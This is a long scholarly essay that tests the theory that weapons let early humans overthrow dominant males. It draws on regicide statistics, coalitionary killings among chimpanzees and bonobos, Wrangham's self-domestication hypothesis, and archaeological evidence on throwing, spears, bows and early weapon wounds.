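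Gintis and colleagues link modern democracy to the rifle, which had made large numbers of ordinary foot soldiers decisive in war by the early twentieth century. They argue that conscripts would not fight wholeheartedly for a society that gave them no say in its government. Yet the Russian and German empires raised huge conscript armies before 1914 without giving their people control of the government. A conscript also uses his rifle under officers' orders and hands it back when he leaves, so he is not armed in the way a Hadza man is.

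Quantitative studies support part of Andreski's argument. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared top income tax rates in the twentieth century and found that countries which mobilised mass armies for the First World War raised these rates much more than others did. This is good evidence that mass war led governments to take more from the rich, but a dictatorship can also tax its rich heavily. In *Jumping the Gun* (2023), Jacob Hariri and Asger Wingender argue that modern weapons spread to poor autocracies ahead of other modern technology, which helped rulers suppress revolts and made democracy less likely.

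Tanks, aircraft and machine guns are expensive, and a state can keep them in guarded depots. The killability theory predicts less equality under these conditions because few people control the weapons that matter. The theory does not explain why many countries with such arsenals are democracies, so institutions that divide control over the armed forces must matter too.

### What protected rulers

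Guards are the most direct protection, but they also have the best opportunity to kill the ruler. Officers of the Praetorian Guard, which protected Roman emperors, murdered Caligula in AD 41. Rulers have often tried to reduce this danger by recruiting foreigners, as Maquinna did with his captives. Walls make guards more effective, because a few men at a gate can control who comes near. They also protect a ruler while he sleeps, which is when a forager is most vulnerable. Walls are little use against relatives and servants who are already inside.

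Distance protects the ruler of a large state from most of his subjects. People in a forager camp know where everyone sleeps, so they can ambush a man who gives them orders. A peasant who lives several days' travel from the capital may never see the king. He can usually reach only the officials who pass on the king's orders, and if he kills a tax collector, soldiers come to punish him.

Rulers were still at risk of murder. In *Killing Kings* (2011), the criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 European monarchs who ruled between 600 and 1800. About 15% were murdered, or roughly one for every 100 years of rule. Monarchy survived these killings because someone else usually took the throne, and the killer's own side had often wanted the throne for itself. Foragers who kill a bully in their camp, by contrast, do not have to replace him.

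A successor can also make killing a ruler less worthwhile. The successor inherits the dead man's guards and wealth, and punishing the killers helps secure his own position. In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell examined 961 monarchs in 42 European states and found that they were much less likely to lose their thrones by force where the eldest son inherited. They argue that this was because nobles could support a known heir, who was usually young enough to wait for his father to die.

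Killing a ruler can still change how a country is governed. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders since 1875. A transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt.

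## Killings among chimpanzees and bonobos, which have no weapons

Every human society on record has had weapons, so comparing human societies cannot show whether people could restrain dominant men without them. Chimpanzees and bonobos, humans' closest living relatives, allow a better test. They live in groups with several adult males and females, form coalitions, and do not make weapons for fighting each other.

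Gintis and colleagues argue that chimpanzees still have dominant males because these males are hard to kill. They say that a sleeping male wakes and fights back, and that several attackers can fail to kill him in twenty minutes. They attribute this mainly to chimpanzees' inability to use stones and other dangerous objects effectively. A chimpanzee may throw a large rock during a display, but he rarely hits what he aims at.

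### Sleepers and twenty-minute attacks

Gintis and colleagues cite no observation for the claim about sleepers. It is plausible, but weapons may not be the reason. Chimpanzees sleep in nests in trees, so an attacker has to climb to his victim and will probably shake the branches. Gintis and colleagues think human ancestors also slept in trees until they controlled fire. Moving to the ground may have made sleepers easier to kill, whatever weapons people had by then.

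*Demonic Males* (1996), by Richard Wrangham and Dale Peterson, describes chimpanzee attacks that last twenty minutes. A victim who is alive when his attackers leave may still die of his wounds hours or days later. In 1975, at Gombe in Tanzania, Jane Goodall's team saw five males attack an old male called Goliath for about twenty minutes. He was still alive when they left, but nobody saw him again. He belonged to a faction that had split from the main community. Males of the other faction killed all six of its males and an adult female over four years, according to Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*.

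### The killing of Pimu

The clearest case of chimpanzees killing their own top-ranking male, or alpha, took place at Mahale in Tanzania on 2 October 2011. Kaburu, Inoue and Newton-Fisher (2013), in *Death of the Alpha*, reconstructed it from a video of part of the attack and from separate interviews, conducted within a week, with a tourist guide and two trackers.

Pimu was 23 and had been alpha since 2007. That morning he bit the second-ranked male, Primus, while the two were grooming. They fought for at least 35 seconds and both suffered bad cuts. Primus then ran towards the other males, screaming for support, and soon left the area. By eleven o'clock four males had surrounded Pimu. They included Alofu, the third-ranked male, whom Pimu had displaced as alpha, and Kalunde, a former alpha aged about 48, whom Pimu had often supported against other males.

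Two males threatened Pimu's attackers, and one of the two, Darwin, kept returning to help him. About 45 minutes into the attack, a female and another male bit one of the attackers, but Alofu drove them off. Pimu eventually gave Alofu a pant-grunt, the call chimpanzees use to acknowledge a superior, but the four attacked him again. He was dead by 13:25, almost two and a half hours after the attack began. Kaburu and colleagues report only one wound among the four, a cut behind one of Alofu's knees.

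Four unarmed males could therefore kill the highest-ranking male in their community, despite opposition and with little harm to themselves. The attack took far longer than one by men with bows would, so defenders had time to intervene, but they were too few or too cautious to stop it. Kaburu and colleagues suggest that the number of attackers may matter more than the ratio of attackers to defenders, because anyone who helps the victim risks becoming the next target.

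The attackers did use objects. A tracker saw Alofu hold Pimu down with a branch, and later saw Kalunde hit the back of Pimu's head with a large stone held in both hands. Kaburu and colleagues think this blow may have killed him. Gintis and colleagues, writing about five years after Kaburu's report, say there is no record of a nonhuman primate using an object to injure or kill one of its own species. They are wrong, but the mistake hardly weakens their theory, because by the time Kalunde picked up the stone, Pimu could no longer flee and might have died anyway.

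The aftermath of the killing is stronger evidence against the theory. Alofu, one of the killers, took the dead male's place as alpha and kept it when Primus returned almost a week later. The male hierarchy was less stable for a month, but the males did not become more equal.

### The killing of Foudouko

*Intragroup Lethal Aggression in West African Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes verus)* (Pruetz, Boyer Ontl and colleagues, 2017) describes a male at Fongoli in Senegal who died long after losing power. Foudouko was alpha from about 2005 until September 2007, when he lost his rank around the time his main ally suffered a serious leg or hip injury. The following March, most or all of the other males chased him from a water source. He then lived on the edge of the community for more than five years, and observers seldom saw him.

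In 2012 and 2013 Foudouko began to spend time with other males again. The new alpha and Foudouko's old ally, now second-ranked, tolerated him, but most of the others chased him. Between 2 and 3 a.m. on 15 June 2013, observers in camp heard loud calls from chimpanzees moving fast along the ground. At dawn a research assistant found Foudouko's body.

Nobody saw the attack, so its length and the number of attackers are unknown. Pruetz and colleagues infer from wounds on the victim's hands and feet that some males held him while others beat him, and they think he died of internal injuries. Of the twelve other adult males, only one had fresh wounds, and those looked superficial. The killing happened at night, but the calls suggest that the attackers chased him rather than attacking him while he slept.

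The alpha kept his rank after the killing. The next day, the third-ranked male hit the second-ranked one, which was unusual, and the second-ranked male's mother helped him gather three older males to retaliate. The killing may have prevented a former alpha from regaining the top rank, as Ntologi had done at Mahale. Ntologi returned after about nine months of exile and held the top rank for several years before he lost it again and other males apparently killed him.

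Chimpanzees usually get rid of an alpha without killing him. Fongoli had four alphas in eleven years, and three former alphas were still living in Pimu's community when he died. Chimpanzees remove dominant males every few years, but another male takes over each time, so the ability to remove a dominant male does not by itself distinguish foragers from chimpanzees.

### How often chimpanzees kill, and at what odds

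*Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) lists 152 killings from records of 18 chimpanzee communities, studied for a combined 426 years. Researchers observed 58 of the killings, inferred 41 from other evidence and only suspected 53. Males made up 92% of the attackers. Killings were more common where there were more males and where chimpanzees lived at higher density, but human disturbance had no clear effect.

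Of the 99 observed and inferred killings, 62 involved attackers from another community, although chimpanzees meet members of their own group every day and rarely meet their neighbours. Many victims were infants. Pruetz and colleagues report only nine cases in which chimpanzees killed a weaned member of their own community, or one in every 47 years of observation.

In 30 attacks between chimpanzee communities, attackers outnumbered defenders by a median of eight to one, counting all adults and adolescents on each side. This figure is often quoted as if it covered all chimpanzee killings. By Lanchester's square law, if all eight attackers could strike at once, each would face a sixty-fourth of the risk of a duel. Pimu's killers had much worse odds, counting his defenders, but still escaped almost unhurt.

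Other primates also kill without weapons. Pruetz and colleagues list cases in which coalitions of rhesus monkeys and white-faced capuchins killed an adult male of their own group. *Observations of severe and lethal coalitionary attacks in wild mountain gorillas* (Rosenbaum, Vecellio and Stoinski, 2016) reports three group attacks on outside males. Researchers had never seen such attacks until about a quarter of the population lived in large groups with at least three males. The attacks seem to have depended on having enough allies.

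### Why chimpanzees seldom kill their own

The gains from killing neighbours are easier to identify. Chimpanzees at Ngogo in Uganda killed members of neighbouring groups and took over some of their land. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (2025) reports that the Ngogo females then had more young and more of their infants survived. Every member of a community can benefit from a larger territory, but killing a companion removes a male who could have helped to defend it. In National Geographic's *In Rare Killing, Chimpanzees Cannibalize Former Leader* (2017), Michael Wilson, who led the 2014 count, says that "killing your friends is a puzzle".

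Pimu's and Foudouko's communities may have had little need for the males they lost. Kaburu and colleagues suggest that Pimu's group faced little threat from its neighbours at the time. Foudouko's community, at Fongoli, hardly ever met another community, and it had up to 1.7 adult males for every adult female, so rivalry within the group was intense.

Among chimpanzees, dependence seems to protect males from their own companions. This is a problem for Gintis and colleagues, who say that dependence on one another helped to make foragers equal. A forager camp that relies on a good hunter's meat, or on a strong man's help against outsiders, also has a reason to put up with his bullying, so dependence favours equality only if the bully needs the camp more than it needs him.

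Recent killings at Ngogo show what can happen when chimpanzees no longer need one another. The community once had nearly 200 members, but it began to divide in 2015 and by 2018 had become two groups, Western and Central. KIOS's *What a chimpanzee 'civil war' can teach us* (2026) reports that the Western chimpanzees first killed an adolescent male called Errol, and then at least six adults and 17 infants over the next seven years. According to Pulse Uganda's *World researchers stunned as Ugandan chimpanzees launch vicious 'civil war' in Kibaale*, Reuters put the confirmed toll at 28 after further deaths in 2025 and 2026.

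The killers won individual attacks even though they came from what had been the smaller of the two clusters. They also knew their victims well, so familiarity alone evidently does not stop chimpanzees from killing, and neither does the lack of weapons. But these attacks were between groups that had already separated, so they are not an example of chimpanzees bringing down a bully in their own group.

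### Female coalitions in bonobos

Male bonobos are larger than females but do not generally dominate them. In *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (2025), Martin Surbeck and colleagues analysed nearly thirty years of records from six wild communities. Females won 61% of 1,786 conflicts with males, and the average female outranked about 70% of the males in her community.

Surbeck and colleagues compared several explanations for female bonobos' power over males, including the possibility that males defer because they cannot tell when a female is fertile and so gain little by coercing her. The evidence best supported the explanation that females gain power by forming coalitions. In 85% of the coalitions they recorded, females acted together against males, and females had more power where they did this more often. Most female bonobos leave the group they were born in, so these allies are usually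 not close relatives. Female power also varied widely between communities, which suggests that males remain dominant where females do not form coalitions.

A male bonobo who could beat any one female has to face several together, and he usually gives way without a serious injury. This levelling happens without weapons, so it weakens the claim that only weapons can cancel out an advantage in strength.

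Female bonobo coalitions can also be dangerous. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (2026) describes an attack by five females and a male on a mother from another group in a fruiting tree. She was separated from her infant, which died. The researchers stress that this was a single event and that parts of it resembled earlier cases in which bonobos adopted infants from other groups. Wilson and colleagues found only one suspected killing in 92 years of bonobo observation, so bonobo females apparently restrain males with very little killing.

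### Do bonobos refute the theory?

Gintis and colleagues said they would be wrong if there were an unarmed primate society that suppresses dominators and has no ranks. The table compares three candidate societies with that description.

| Part of the condition | Chimpanzees | Bonobos | Muriquis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several males and females in a group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No lethal weapons | Yes, apart from the stone at Mahale | Yes | Yes |
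| Members suppress dominators | Sometimes, but another male takes over | Females suppress males | Little sign of it |
| No dominance hierarchy | No | No | Nearly |

Bonobos do not meet the condition. The females have reduced one kind of domination, but both sexes still have ranks, and males still compete with one another for the top positions. Gintis and colleagues think individual males monopolise matings even less among bonobos than among chimpanzees. However, a genetic comparison that Surbeck and colleagues published in 2017 found that a few males father a larger share of the young among bonobos than among chimpanzees.

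Gintis and colleagues write that the pattern of dominance in bonobos strongly resembles that of chimpanzees, apart from females' priority in feeding. This is hard to accept for relations between the sexes, because researchers have now recorded female bonobos winning most of their conflicts with males.

Requiring a whole society without ranks is also a poor test of whether weapons are needed, because forager societies mostly lack rulers among men but can still have men who dominate women. A fairer test is whether unarmed animals can jointly subdue individuals stronger than any of them, and bonobo females do this to males. No unarmed primate is known to have abolished rank among males who compete hard for mates, so the theory could still be true in the narrower form that weapons are needed for that.

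Gintis and colleagues set muriquis aside because the males hardly compete for mates, but Pruetz and colleagues list a killing that slightly weakens the case for excluding them. In Brazil, a coalition of at least six male muriquis and a female killed an adult male, apparently in competition over mating. One killing does not show that muriquis are competitive in general, but it would be useful to know how often males attack one another and whether the others then restrain the attackers.

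### Wrangham's execution hypothesis

Wrangham accepts that foragers overthrew their alpha males, but he attributes this mostly to planning. He distinguishes reactive aggression, an angry response to a threat or an insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned and can be quite calm. Punching someone in a quarrel is reactive, while waiting beside a path to kill someone is proactive. Wrangham thinks humans have unusually little reactive aggression and a great deal of proactive aggression.

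Wrangham argues that language allowed men to plan the killing of a bully so that he had little chance to fight back, and that groups then killed hot-tempered men repeatedly over many generations. Because temper is partly inherited, these killings in his view gradually made people calmer, somewhat as breeders produce tame animals. He calls this self-domestication and thinks it has gone on for at least 300,000 years.

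Kaburu and colleagues regard the fatal attack on Pimu as an opportunity that Alofu seized after a fight between two other males. During the attack Kalunde held out an arm to Alofu, a common way for chimpanzees to ask for support. The males do not seem to have agreed in advance who would take part, and at least two of them supported Pimu. Humans planning such a killing could win over the victim's supporters beforehand or wait until they were away. They could also agree that nobody would replace the dead man, which is the agreement that would lead to equality.

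#### Evidence from behaviour and bones

*War for Peace Among Wild Chimpanzees*, in Behavioral Scientist, describes a study by Wrangham and colleagues which found that chimpanzees and traditional hunter-gatherers kill at similar rates, but that nonlethal aggression is far more common among chimpanzees. These findings fit Wrangham's distinction, since we would expect them if humans had become less hot-tempered but no less able to kill on purpose, though they do not show that executions caused the change.

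Wrangham's other main evidence is anatomical. Compared with earlier humans, modern ones have smaller faces and lighter skulls, and men differ less from women. Many domesticated mammals differ from their wild ancestors in similar ways. In a Siberian experiment that began in 1959, researchers bred foxes only for tameness, and floppy ears, white patches and other changes became more common. If selection against aggression produces such changes as a side effect, the changes in human skulls may be evidence of that selection.

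In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Kathryn Lord and colleagues objected that the Siberian foxes descended from Canadian farm foxes, some of which already had these features. They also found that few domesticated species show the full set of changes. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment for decades, and her colleagues replied that the Canadian foxes were far less tame than the Siberian strain. That is better evidence of selection for tameness than of the link between tameness and anatomy, which Wrangham needs in order to use skulls as evidence of temper.

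#### Could rare executions change human nature?

Executions are probably rare, and nobody knows how often they happened in the distant past. A standard formula for selective breeding indicates how much this matters:

R = h² × S

S is the difference between the average of those who become parents and the average of everyone. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation that offspring reliably inherit, and R is the change in the next generation.

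If groups executed the most aggressive 1% of men in every generation, before they had children, the average aggression of the remaining men would fall by about 0.027 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of the usual spread). Women's average would not change, so S, the change averaged over both sexes, would be about 0.013. With a heritability of 0.4, within the range that twin studies suggest, R, the change in the next generation, would be about 0.005. Aggression would then fall by one standard deviation in about 190 generations, or less than 5,000 years. If groups executed only one man in a thousand, the same change would take nearly 40,000 years, which is well within the time that Wrangham allows.

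Rarity alone is therefore a weak objection, because the calculation depends much more on whom the groups killed and when. /Twi and Gau had each killed several people before others killed them, so they may already have had children. People executed for sorcery may not have been hot-tempered. Aggressive men who escaped execution may also have had more children than others. If groups executed one in ten of the most aggressive men, and the other nine each had 20% more children than average, the ten together would have 8% more children than average even if the executed man had none, and selection would favour aggression.

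#### Other ways to become less aggressive

Rival explanations hold that aggressive men may have left fewer children without being executed, because women preferred calmer men or because people refused to hunt and share with hotheads. Wrangham replies that a determined bully can take food and women by force whether or not he is liked, so others need some way to use force against him. This reply is strong when nobody can escape the bully, but much weaker among mobile foragers, who can move camp and leave him behind.

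Wrangham, Brian Hare and Victoria Wobber proposed in 2012 that bonobos also domesticated themselves, because female coalitions kept males from benefiting from aggression. If so, a species can become calmer without language, weapons or executions. But Maud Mouginot and colleagues reported in 2024 that male bonobos behaved aggressively more often than male chimpanzees, mostly towards other males. Bonobos may have become less inclined to kill or to attack females without becoming calm overall. They are therefore doubtful evidence for self-domestication in general, and they don't directly support the idea that executions drove it in humans.

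### What weapons add

A group does not seem to need weapons to kill a dominant male. Chimpanzees at Mahale killed one with a stone, though they may not have needed it, and attackers at several sites have killed adult males with their teeth, hands and feet. Gintis and colleagues are right that such killings are slow, but they underestimate how safe the attackers can be. Humans lack a chimpanzee's large canine teeth, so an unarmed human group would probably find killing harder, though a human victim would also be easier to injure than a chimpanzee.

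Weapons matter much more to Woodburn's secret killer, who acts alone, than to Boehm's coalition. Neither Kaburu and colleagues nor Pruetz and colleagues describe a chimpanzee known to have killed another adult male of his group alone. A man with a spear or a poisoned arrow can do so in seconds, before anyone comes to help. Weapons also help a coalition by shortening the attack. Pimu's defenders had more than two hours to intervene, while the brothers of a man attacked with weapons in his sleep might have no time to do so.

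Neither version explains why nobody takes the dead ruler's place. Alofu was as killable as Pimu had been, but he still became alpha. Better weapons might have shortened his rule, but a series of short reigns is not equality. Equality requires the others to treat each new would-be ruler as they treated the last one. Wrangham's emphasis on shared plans is more useful here than in his account of temper, because people who can agree on a killing can also agree in advance to resist anyone who tries to take power afterward.

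## When humans became able to kill at a distance

If weapons ended the rule of dominant males, people must have had usable weapons before that rule ended. Early weapons are hard to find or recognize because most were probably wood, which rots, or plain stones, which look the same whether or not anyone threw them. A fossil shoulder can show that its owner was able to throw, and a spear among butchered horses shows that people hunted, but only a wounded skeleton can show that someone used a weapon on a person.

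### How the shoulder powers a throw

The oldest evidence is anatomical. According to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, other great apes usually throw underarm, over short distances and with poor aim. A human thrower steps towards the target with the arm cocked and the elbow bent. The torso turns first and the forearm lags behind, which twists the upper arm backwards and stretches the tissues around the shoulder. As the elbow straightens, these tissues spring back and spin the upper arm forwards. The spin can exceed 9,000 degrees per second, faster than any other human movement.

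Roach, Venkadesan and colleagues (2013), in *Elastic energy storage in the shoulder and the evolution of high-speed throwing*, calculated that the shoulder muscles could supply at most half the power of this spin. To find the source of the rest, they recorded 20 trained male throwers pitching a baseball at a target ten metres away. As the men cocked their arms, the upper arm twisted on average 57 degrees further than their muscles alone could turn it, and the shoulder absorbed about 201 joules of energy. The forward spin then took 346 joules. The researchers did not measure how much of the absorbed energy the stretched tissues returned, but if it was 90%, as they assumed, it supplied about 54% of the work.

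When the men threw again in a brace that reduced the backward twist by about 24 degrees, the ball left their hands 8% more slowly. This supports the idea that the shoulder works like a slingshot. But the ball lost only about 15% of its energy, and a stone that lost as much could still crack a skull. The brace did not reproduce an ape's shoulder, so the experiment cannot show how dangerous an ancestor with a more ape-like build would have been.

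### Dating the throwing shoulder

Roach and colleagues link the slingshot effect to three features that chimpanzees lack. A tall, flexible waist lets the torso turn separately from the hips. Low humeral torsion, meaning less twist between the two ends of the upper-arm bone, lets the arm rotate further back. A shoulder socket that faces sideways, not upwards, lines up the chest muscle with the turning torso. The waist and the low torsion already appear in *Australopithecus*, an earlier group of upright-walking human relatives, but the earliest certain evidence of the sideways socket is in *Homo erectus*. Roach and colleagues therefore date fast throwing to about two million years ago. Because signs of big-game hunting appear at about the same time, they conclude that natural selection favoured good throwers for their greater success in hunting.

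Susan Larson, an anatomist at Stony Brook University, disagrees. Archaeology's *No Changeups on the Savannah* (2013) reports that she reconstructs the *Homo erectus* shoulder differently and thinks *Homo heidelbergensis* was the first species with modern throwing ability. That would make the ability more than a million years younger. She also disputed the claim that shoulder tendons store the energy, according to Physics Today's *Debate over advent of humans throwing ability stirred by video analysis* (2013). Michael Rainbow, one of Roach's co-authors, acknowledged in comments to Harvard Medical School that the team did not know where in the shoulder the energy goes.

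Part of the dispute is whether *Homo erectus* had narrow shoulders with the blades set too far forward to throw well. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic*, a 2021 paper, argues that the collarbone of *Homo erectus* was within the modern range when measured against the upper arm, and that shoulder width does not predict how well people throw. It acknowledges that *Homo erectus* had lower humeral torsion than modern people and that the effect on its throwing is unknown.

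Torsion is weak evidence in any case. Roach and colleagues had only two *Homo erectus* upper-arm bones to compare, and Hawks points out in *Fossil profile* that gibbons, which are not known as throwers, also have low torsion. *Homo erectus* could probably throw better than a chimpanzee, but we cannot tell from the bones how much better, or what it threw.

### Stones

Barbara Isaac thought throwing began even earlier. In *Throwing and human evolution* (1987), she cited anatomical studies suggesting that the hand of *Australopithecus afarensis*, which lived more than three million years ago, could throw with precision and force. She also collected early reports of people throwing stones in fights. As Gintis and colleagues summarise them, foragers in several parts of the world stoned the first Europeans to intrude on them, and inflicted serious casualties faster than muskets could. Since this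 happened at first contact, the foragers probably hadn't developed the skill in response to Europeans.

The explorer La Pérouse lost twelve men this way in Samoa in 1787, although his landing party had muskets. The Samoans were farmers, and perhaps a thousand of them were on the beach. Such accounts are good evidence that thrown stones can kill armed men, but a forager camp with a dozen men could not throw that many stones at once. The accounts also describe fights with outsiders, not attacks on a bully within the group.

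Isaac argued that some stones from Olduvai in Tanzania, including carefully shaped balls more than a million years old, were the right size and shape for throwing. Leeds Beckett University describes a later study in which researchers simulated how 55 stone balls from the Cave of Hearths in South Africa would fly if an expert threw them. The researchers judged most of the balls suitable as weapons. But a stone suitable for throwing may have been used as a hammer, and Gintis and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned whether early humans used stones to drive off predators.

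The theory requires a weapon that everyone can get, and stones meet this requirement better than any later weapon because nobody can keep them from anyone else. But they do less than later weapons to offset differences in strength, since a strong man can throw a heavier stone and throw it harder.

### Wooden spears and a new date for Schöningen

The oldest known spear is a broken piece of yew from Clacton-on-Sea in England, about 400,000 years old. It shows that people sharpened wood into weapons, but not how they used them. Stone spear points may be older. Daniel Lieberman, another of Roach's co-authors, put the earliest at about 500,000 years old. If he is right, a pointed stick was the deadliest thing hunters could throw for some 1.5 million years before that.

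The most complete early weapons come from an opencast mine at Schöningen in Germany. Hutson, Bittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Revised age for Schöningen hunting spears indicates intensification of Neanderthal cooperative behavior*, count nine spears, a lance and six double-pointed sticks among the butchered remains of more than 50 horses. Hunters had ambushed the horses on a lake shore on several occasions. Archaeologists first dated the spears to about 400,000 years ago and later to about 300,000, the date still used in *The wooden artifacts from Schöningen's Spear Horizon* (2024).

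Hutson and colleagues argue that the spears are about 200,000 years old. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. After death these slowly turn into their right-handed mirror images, so the proportion of right-handed ones rises with age. The researchers measured this proportion in the hard lids of freshwater snail shells from the layer that held the spears. It was clearly lower than in lids from German sites about 400,000 years old, and slightly higher than at a site from the previous warm period, about 125,000 years ago. It was close to the proportion at a Danish site from the warm period between those two dates.

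They had only four lids, and the reference data for continental Europe are still incomplete, so the date may change again. But the earlier estimates relied on layers beneath the spears, which could give only a maximum age. If the new date is right, the hunters were Neanderthals. Phillips and colleagues, who modelled the effects of weapons on cooperation, put the oldest complete hunting weapons at 400,000 years, twice the new figure.

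The loss of 200,000 years does not matter much to the theory, because the Clacton spear's date has not changed. The horses may be more relevant. Hutson and colleagues think the hunters killed whole family groups of horses, which takes planning and cooperation. People who could surround a herd without alarming it could probably also have ambushed a man.

### Trials with replica spears

Many archaeologists believed spears like these were accurate only up to five or ten metres. Milks, Parker and Pope (2019), in *External ballistics of Pleistocene hand-thrown spears*, tested this with six male javelin throwers and two spruce replicas of a Schöningen spear, weighing 760 and 800 grams. Each man made 20 throws, most at a hay bale about a metre long and half a metre high. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these results. One assumes five men throw independently, and the other uses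 the average release speed of about 16 metres per second.

| Distance | Throws that hit | Chance that at least one of five hits | Time in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 58% | 99% | 0.3 seconds |
| 10 m | 25% | 76% | 0.6 seconds |
| 15 m | 25% | 76% | 0.9 seconds |
| 20 m | 17% | 60% | 1.3 seconds |
| 25 m | 0% | 0% | 1.6 seconds |

The spears hit with an average energy of 108 joules, more than any arrow or spear-thrower dart delivers, because they are much heavier. A baseball pitched at 90 miles per hour carries about as much energy but has no sharp point. Milks and colleagues did not test how deeply the spears would penetrate flesh. They cautiously estimated the useful range at 15 to 20 metres.

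These hit rates are probably too low for experienced hunters. The athletes had trained for distance rather than accuracy. They also did better when the target was taller. At ten metres, they hit an upright bale with 33% of throws and a flat one with 17%, and a standing man is taller than either. Early accounts describe accurate throws of up to 50 metres or more by the Tiwi and the Tasmanians, who had no bows or spear-throwers. However, a man can dodge, unlike a bale, and if he sees a spear leave the thrower's hand ten metres away, he has more than half a second to move.

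A lone man with such a spear would therefore take a serious risk by attacking an alert opponent from ten metres. He would probably miss and be left without his weapon. Five men throwing together would probably hit at least once. Hand-thrown spears fit Boehm's and Bingham's armed group much better than Woodburn's lone killer, unless the lone killer gets very close.

The best thrower hit three times as often as the worst, and heavier men tended to hit more often. Milks and colleagues suggest that hunters needed a robust build and years of practice to use these spears well. This is a problem for a theory in which weapons cancel out physical advantages. For much of prehistory, the best available projectile may have been most dangerous when thrown by a big, practised man, who was also the man most likely to bully others.

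### Thrown or thrust

The trials show that people could have thrown the Schöningen spears, but not that they did. Most of the spears taper at both ends, and those with published measurements are thickest in the front half, like a javelin. Some archaeologists think the spears were too heavy to throw, but the replicas weighed only a little more than the 701-gram average for wooden hand spears collected by anthropologists, so weight is not a strong objection.

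Other finds suggest Neanderthals threw things. *A double-pointed wooden throwing stick from Schöningen, Germany* identifies one of the short sticks from the site as a missile, and cites a report that Tasmanians threw similar sticks 37 metres. An early Neanderthal from Tourville-la-Rivière in France, who lived in the warm period to which Schöningen is now dated, has skeletal damage that could come from repeated throwing. In Ethiopia, researchers found 12 stone spear tips with damage like that on spears thrown at an animal from a short distance. Seven lay beneath 279,000-year-old volcanic ash, according to Science News Explores' *Human ancestors threw spears*.

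Neanderthals also continued to stab prey with spears. *First direct evidence of lion hunting* describes a cave lion that died in Germany 48,000 years ago, apparently from a thrust with a wooden spear. Some anthropologists have argued from the shape of arm bones that only *Homo sapiens* threw regularly, but Milks and colleagues object that the samples are small and that other activities also shape bone. Hunters most likely both threw and stabbed, depending on the animal and how close they could get.

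A thrusting spear keeps its user only slightly beyond the reach of an unarmed man, and a man with his own spear can strike back. If people mainly thrust their spears, several could still surround a victim, but they could not all attack at once from a distance, as Bingham's theory requires.

### Spear-throwers, bows and poison

Archaeologists rarely find spear-throwers, which are hooked rods, so they have to infer how hard stone points struck from how they broke. In *Terminal ballistic analysis of impact fractures reveals the use of spearthrower*, Coppe, Taipale and Rots (2023) compared the fractures on flint points from Maisières-Canal in Belgium with the stresses that different weapons cause. They concluded that hunters there used spear-throwers 31,000 years ago.

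Bows seem to be older than that, at least in Africa. Gintis and colleagues cite reports that people there used bows and arrows about 60,000 years ago. For Europe and Asia, the 2025 paper *Homo sapiens could have hunted with bow and arrow* tested bone and antler points 35,000 to 40,000 years old and found that some could have tipped arrows. The question is hard to settle because the damage on the paper's experimental arrowheads fell within the range found on spears. The old idea that people invented the spear, the spear-thrower and the bow in that order is therefore doubtful.

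In 2026 Sven Isaksson, Anders Högberg and Marlize Lombard reported chemical traces of plant poison on small quartz arrow tips about 60,000 years old, from Umhlatuzana rock shelter in South Africa. The poison comes from a bulb that hunters in the region have used in recent times. The find is direct evidence of poison and, very probably, of the bow, because tips so small would do little harm without one or the other. It is evidence of hunting, but nobody can tell whether anyone aimed such an arrow at a person.

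Poison reduces the advantage of strength more than any spear does. Every weapon known from earlier times gave strong men some advantage when both sides were awake. If Woodburn's lone killer depends on poisoned weapons, he may have been a threat for only about 60,000 years.

### Wounds on early skeletons

The oldest strong evidence that one human killed another involves no projectile. In 2015 Nohemi Sala and colleagues described a skull from the Sima de los Huesos, a cave shaft in northern Spain. The skull is about 430,000 years old, slightly older than the Clacton spear, and has two unhealed holes of nearly the same shape above the left eye. They concluded that someone had struck the victim twice with the same object, probably face to face.

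The earliest known possible victim of a thrown weapon is Shanidar 3, a Neanderthal man who died in Iraq roughly 50,000 years ago with a partly healed cut on a rib. In 2009, Steven Churchill and colleagues stabbed and shot pig carcasses to find out what could have made such a cut, and thought a light thrown spear was most likely. An accident or a knife could also have caused it. The man lived for at least some weeks after the injury.

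Clearer cases come later. Gintis and colleagues list a child from Grimaldi in Italy who lived 27,000 to 36,000 years ago and had a point in the spine, and men from the former Czechoslovakia, from about the same time, with weapon wounds and broken skulls. A man who lived in Egypt some 20,000 years ago had a point in his arm. Gintis and colleagues also report that 40% of the skeletons at Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Nubia, now in Sudan, had weapon wounds. When Isabelle Crevecoeur and colleagues re-examined the cemetery in 2021, they found injuries on 41 of 61 people, many of them from projectiles. Some of the injuries had already healed, so the violence had gone on for years.

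Gintis and colleagues think fighting between groups accounts for most of these wounds. That seems right for Jebel Sahaba, where the injured included women and children, since a child is unlikely to have been attacked for trying to dominate the group. None of the skeletons looks like that of a man executed by his own camp, but such a execution would be hard to identify, because /Twi's body, full of arrows, would look much like that of a man killed by raiders.

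A painting in Remigia cave in Spain shows a man on the ground with arrows in him and a group of archers standing by with their bows raised, one archer for each arrow. Gintis and colleagues suggest that it shows an execution or a revenge raid. The painting probably dates from the early Neolithic, when farming was spreading, so it is too late to be much help in explaining how dominance ended.

The lack of older victims is weak evidence that people weren't killed with weapons earlier. Gintis and colleagues count about 500 individuals in the whole human fossil record before modern times, many of them known from a few fragments. If one person in a hundred had died by a weapon, there would be about five victims among them, and any who were speared in the belly would have no mark on their bones.

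### Comparing the dates

| Approximate age | Find | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million years | *Homo erectus* shoulder | Ability to throw, though critics dispute how well |
| 430,000 years | Skull from northern Spain | Killing of a person at close quarters |
| 400,000 years | Clacton spear | A weapon, probably for hunting |
| Over 279,000 years | Ethiopian spear tips | Hunting, probably by throwing |
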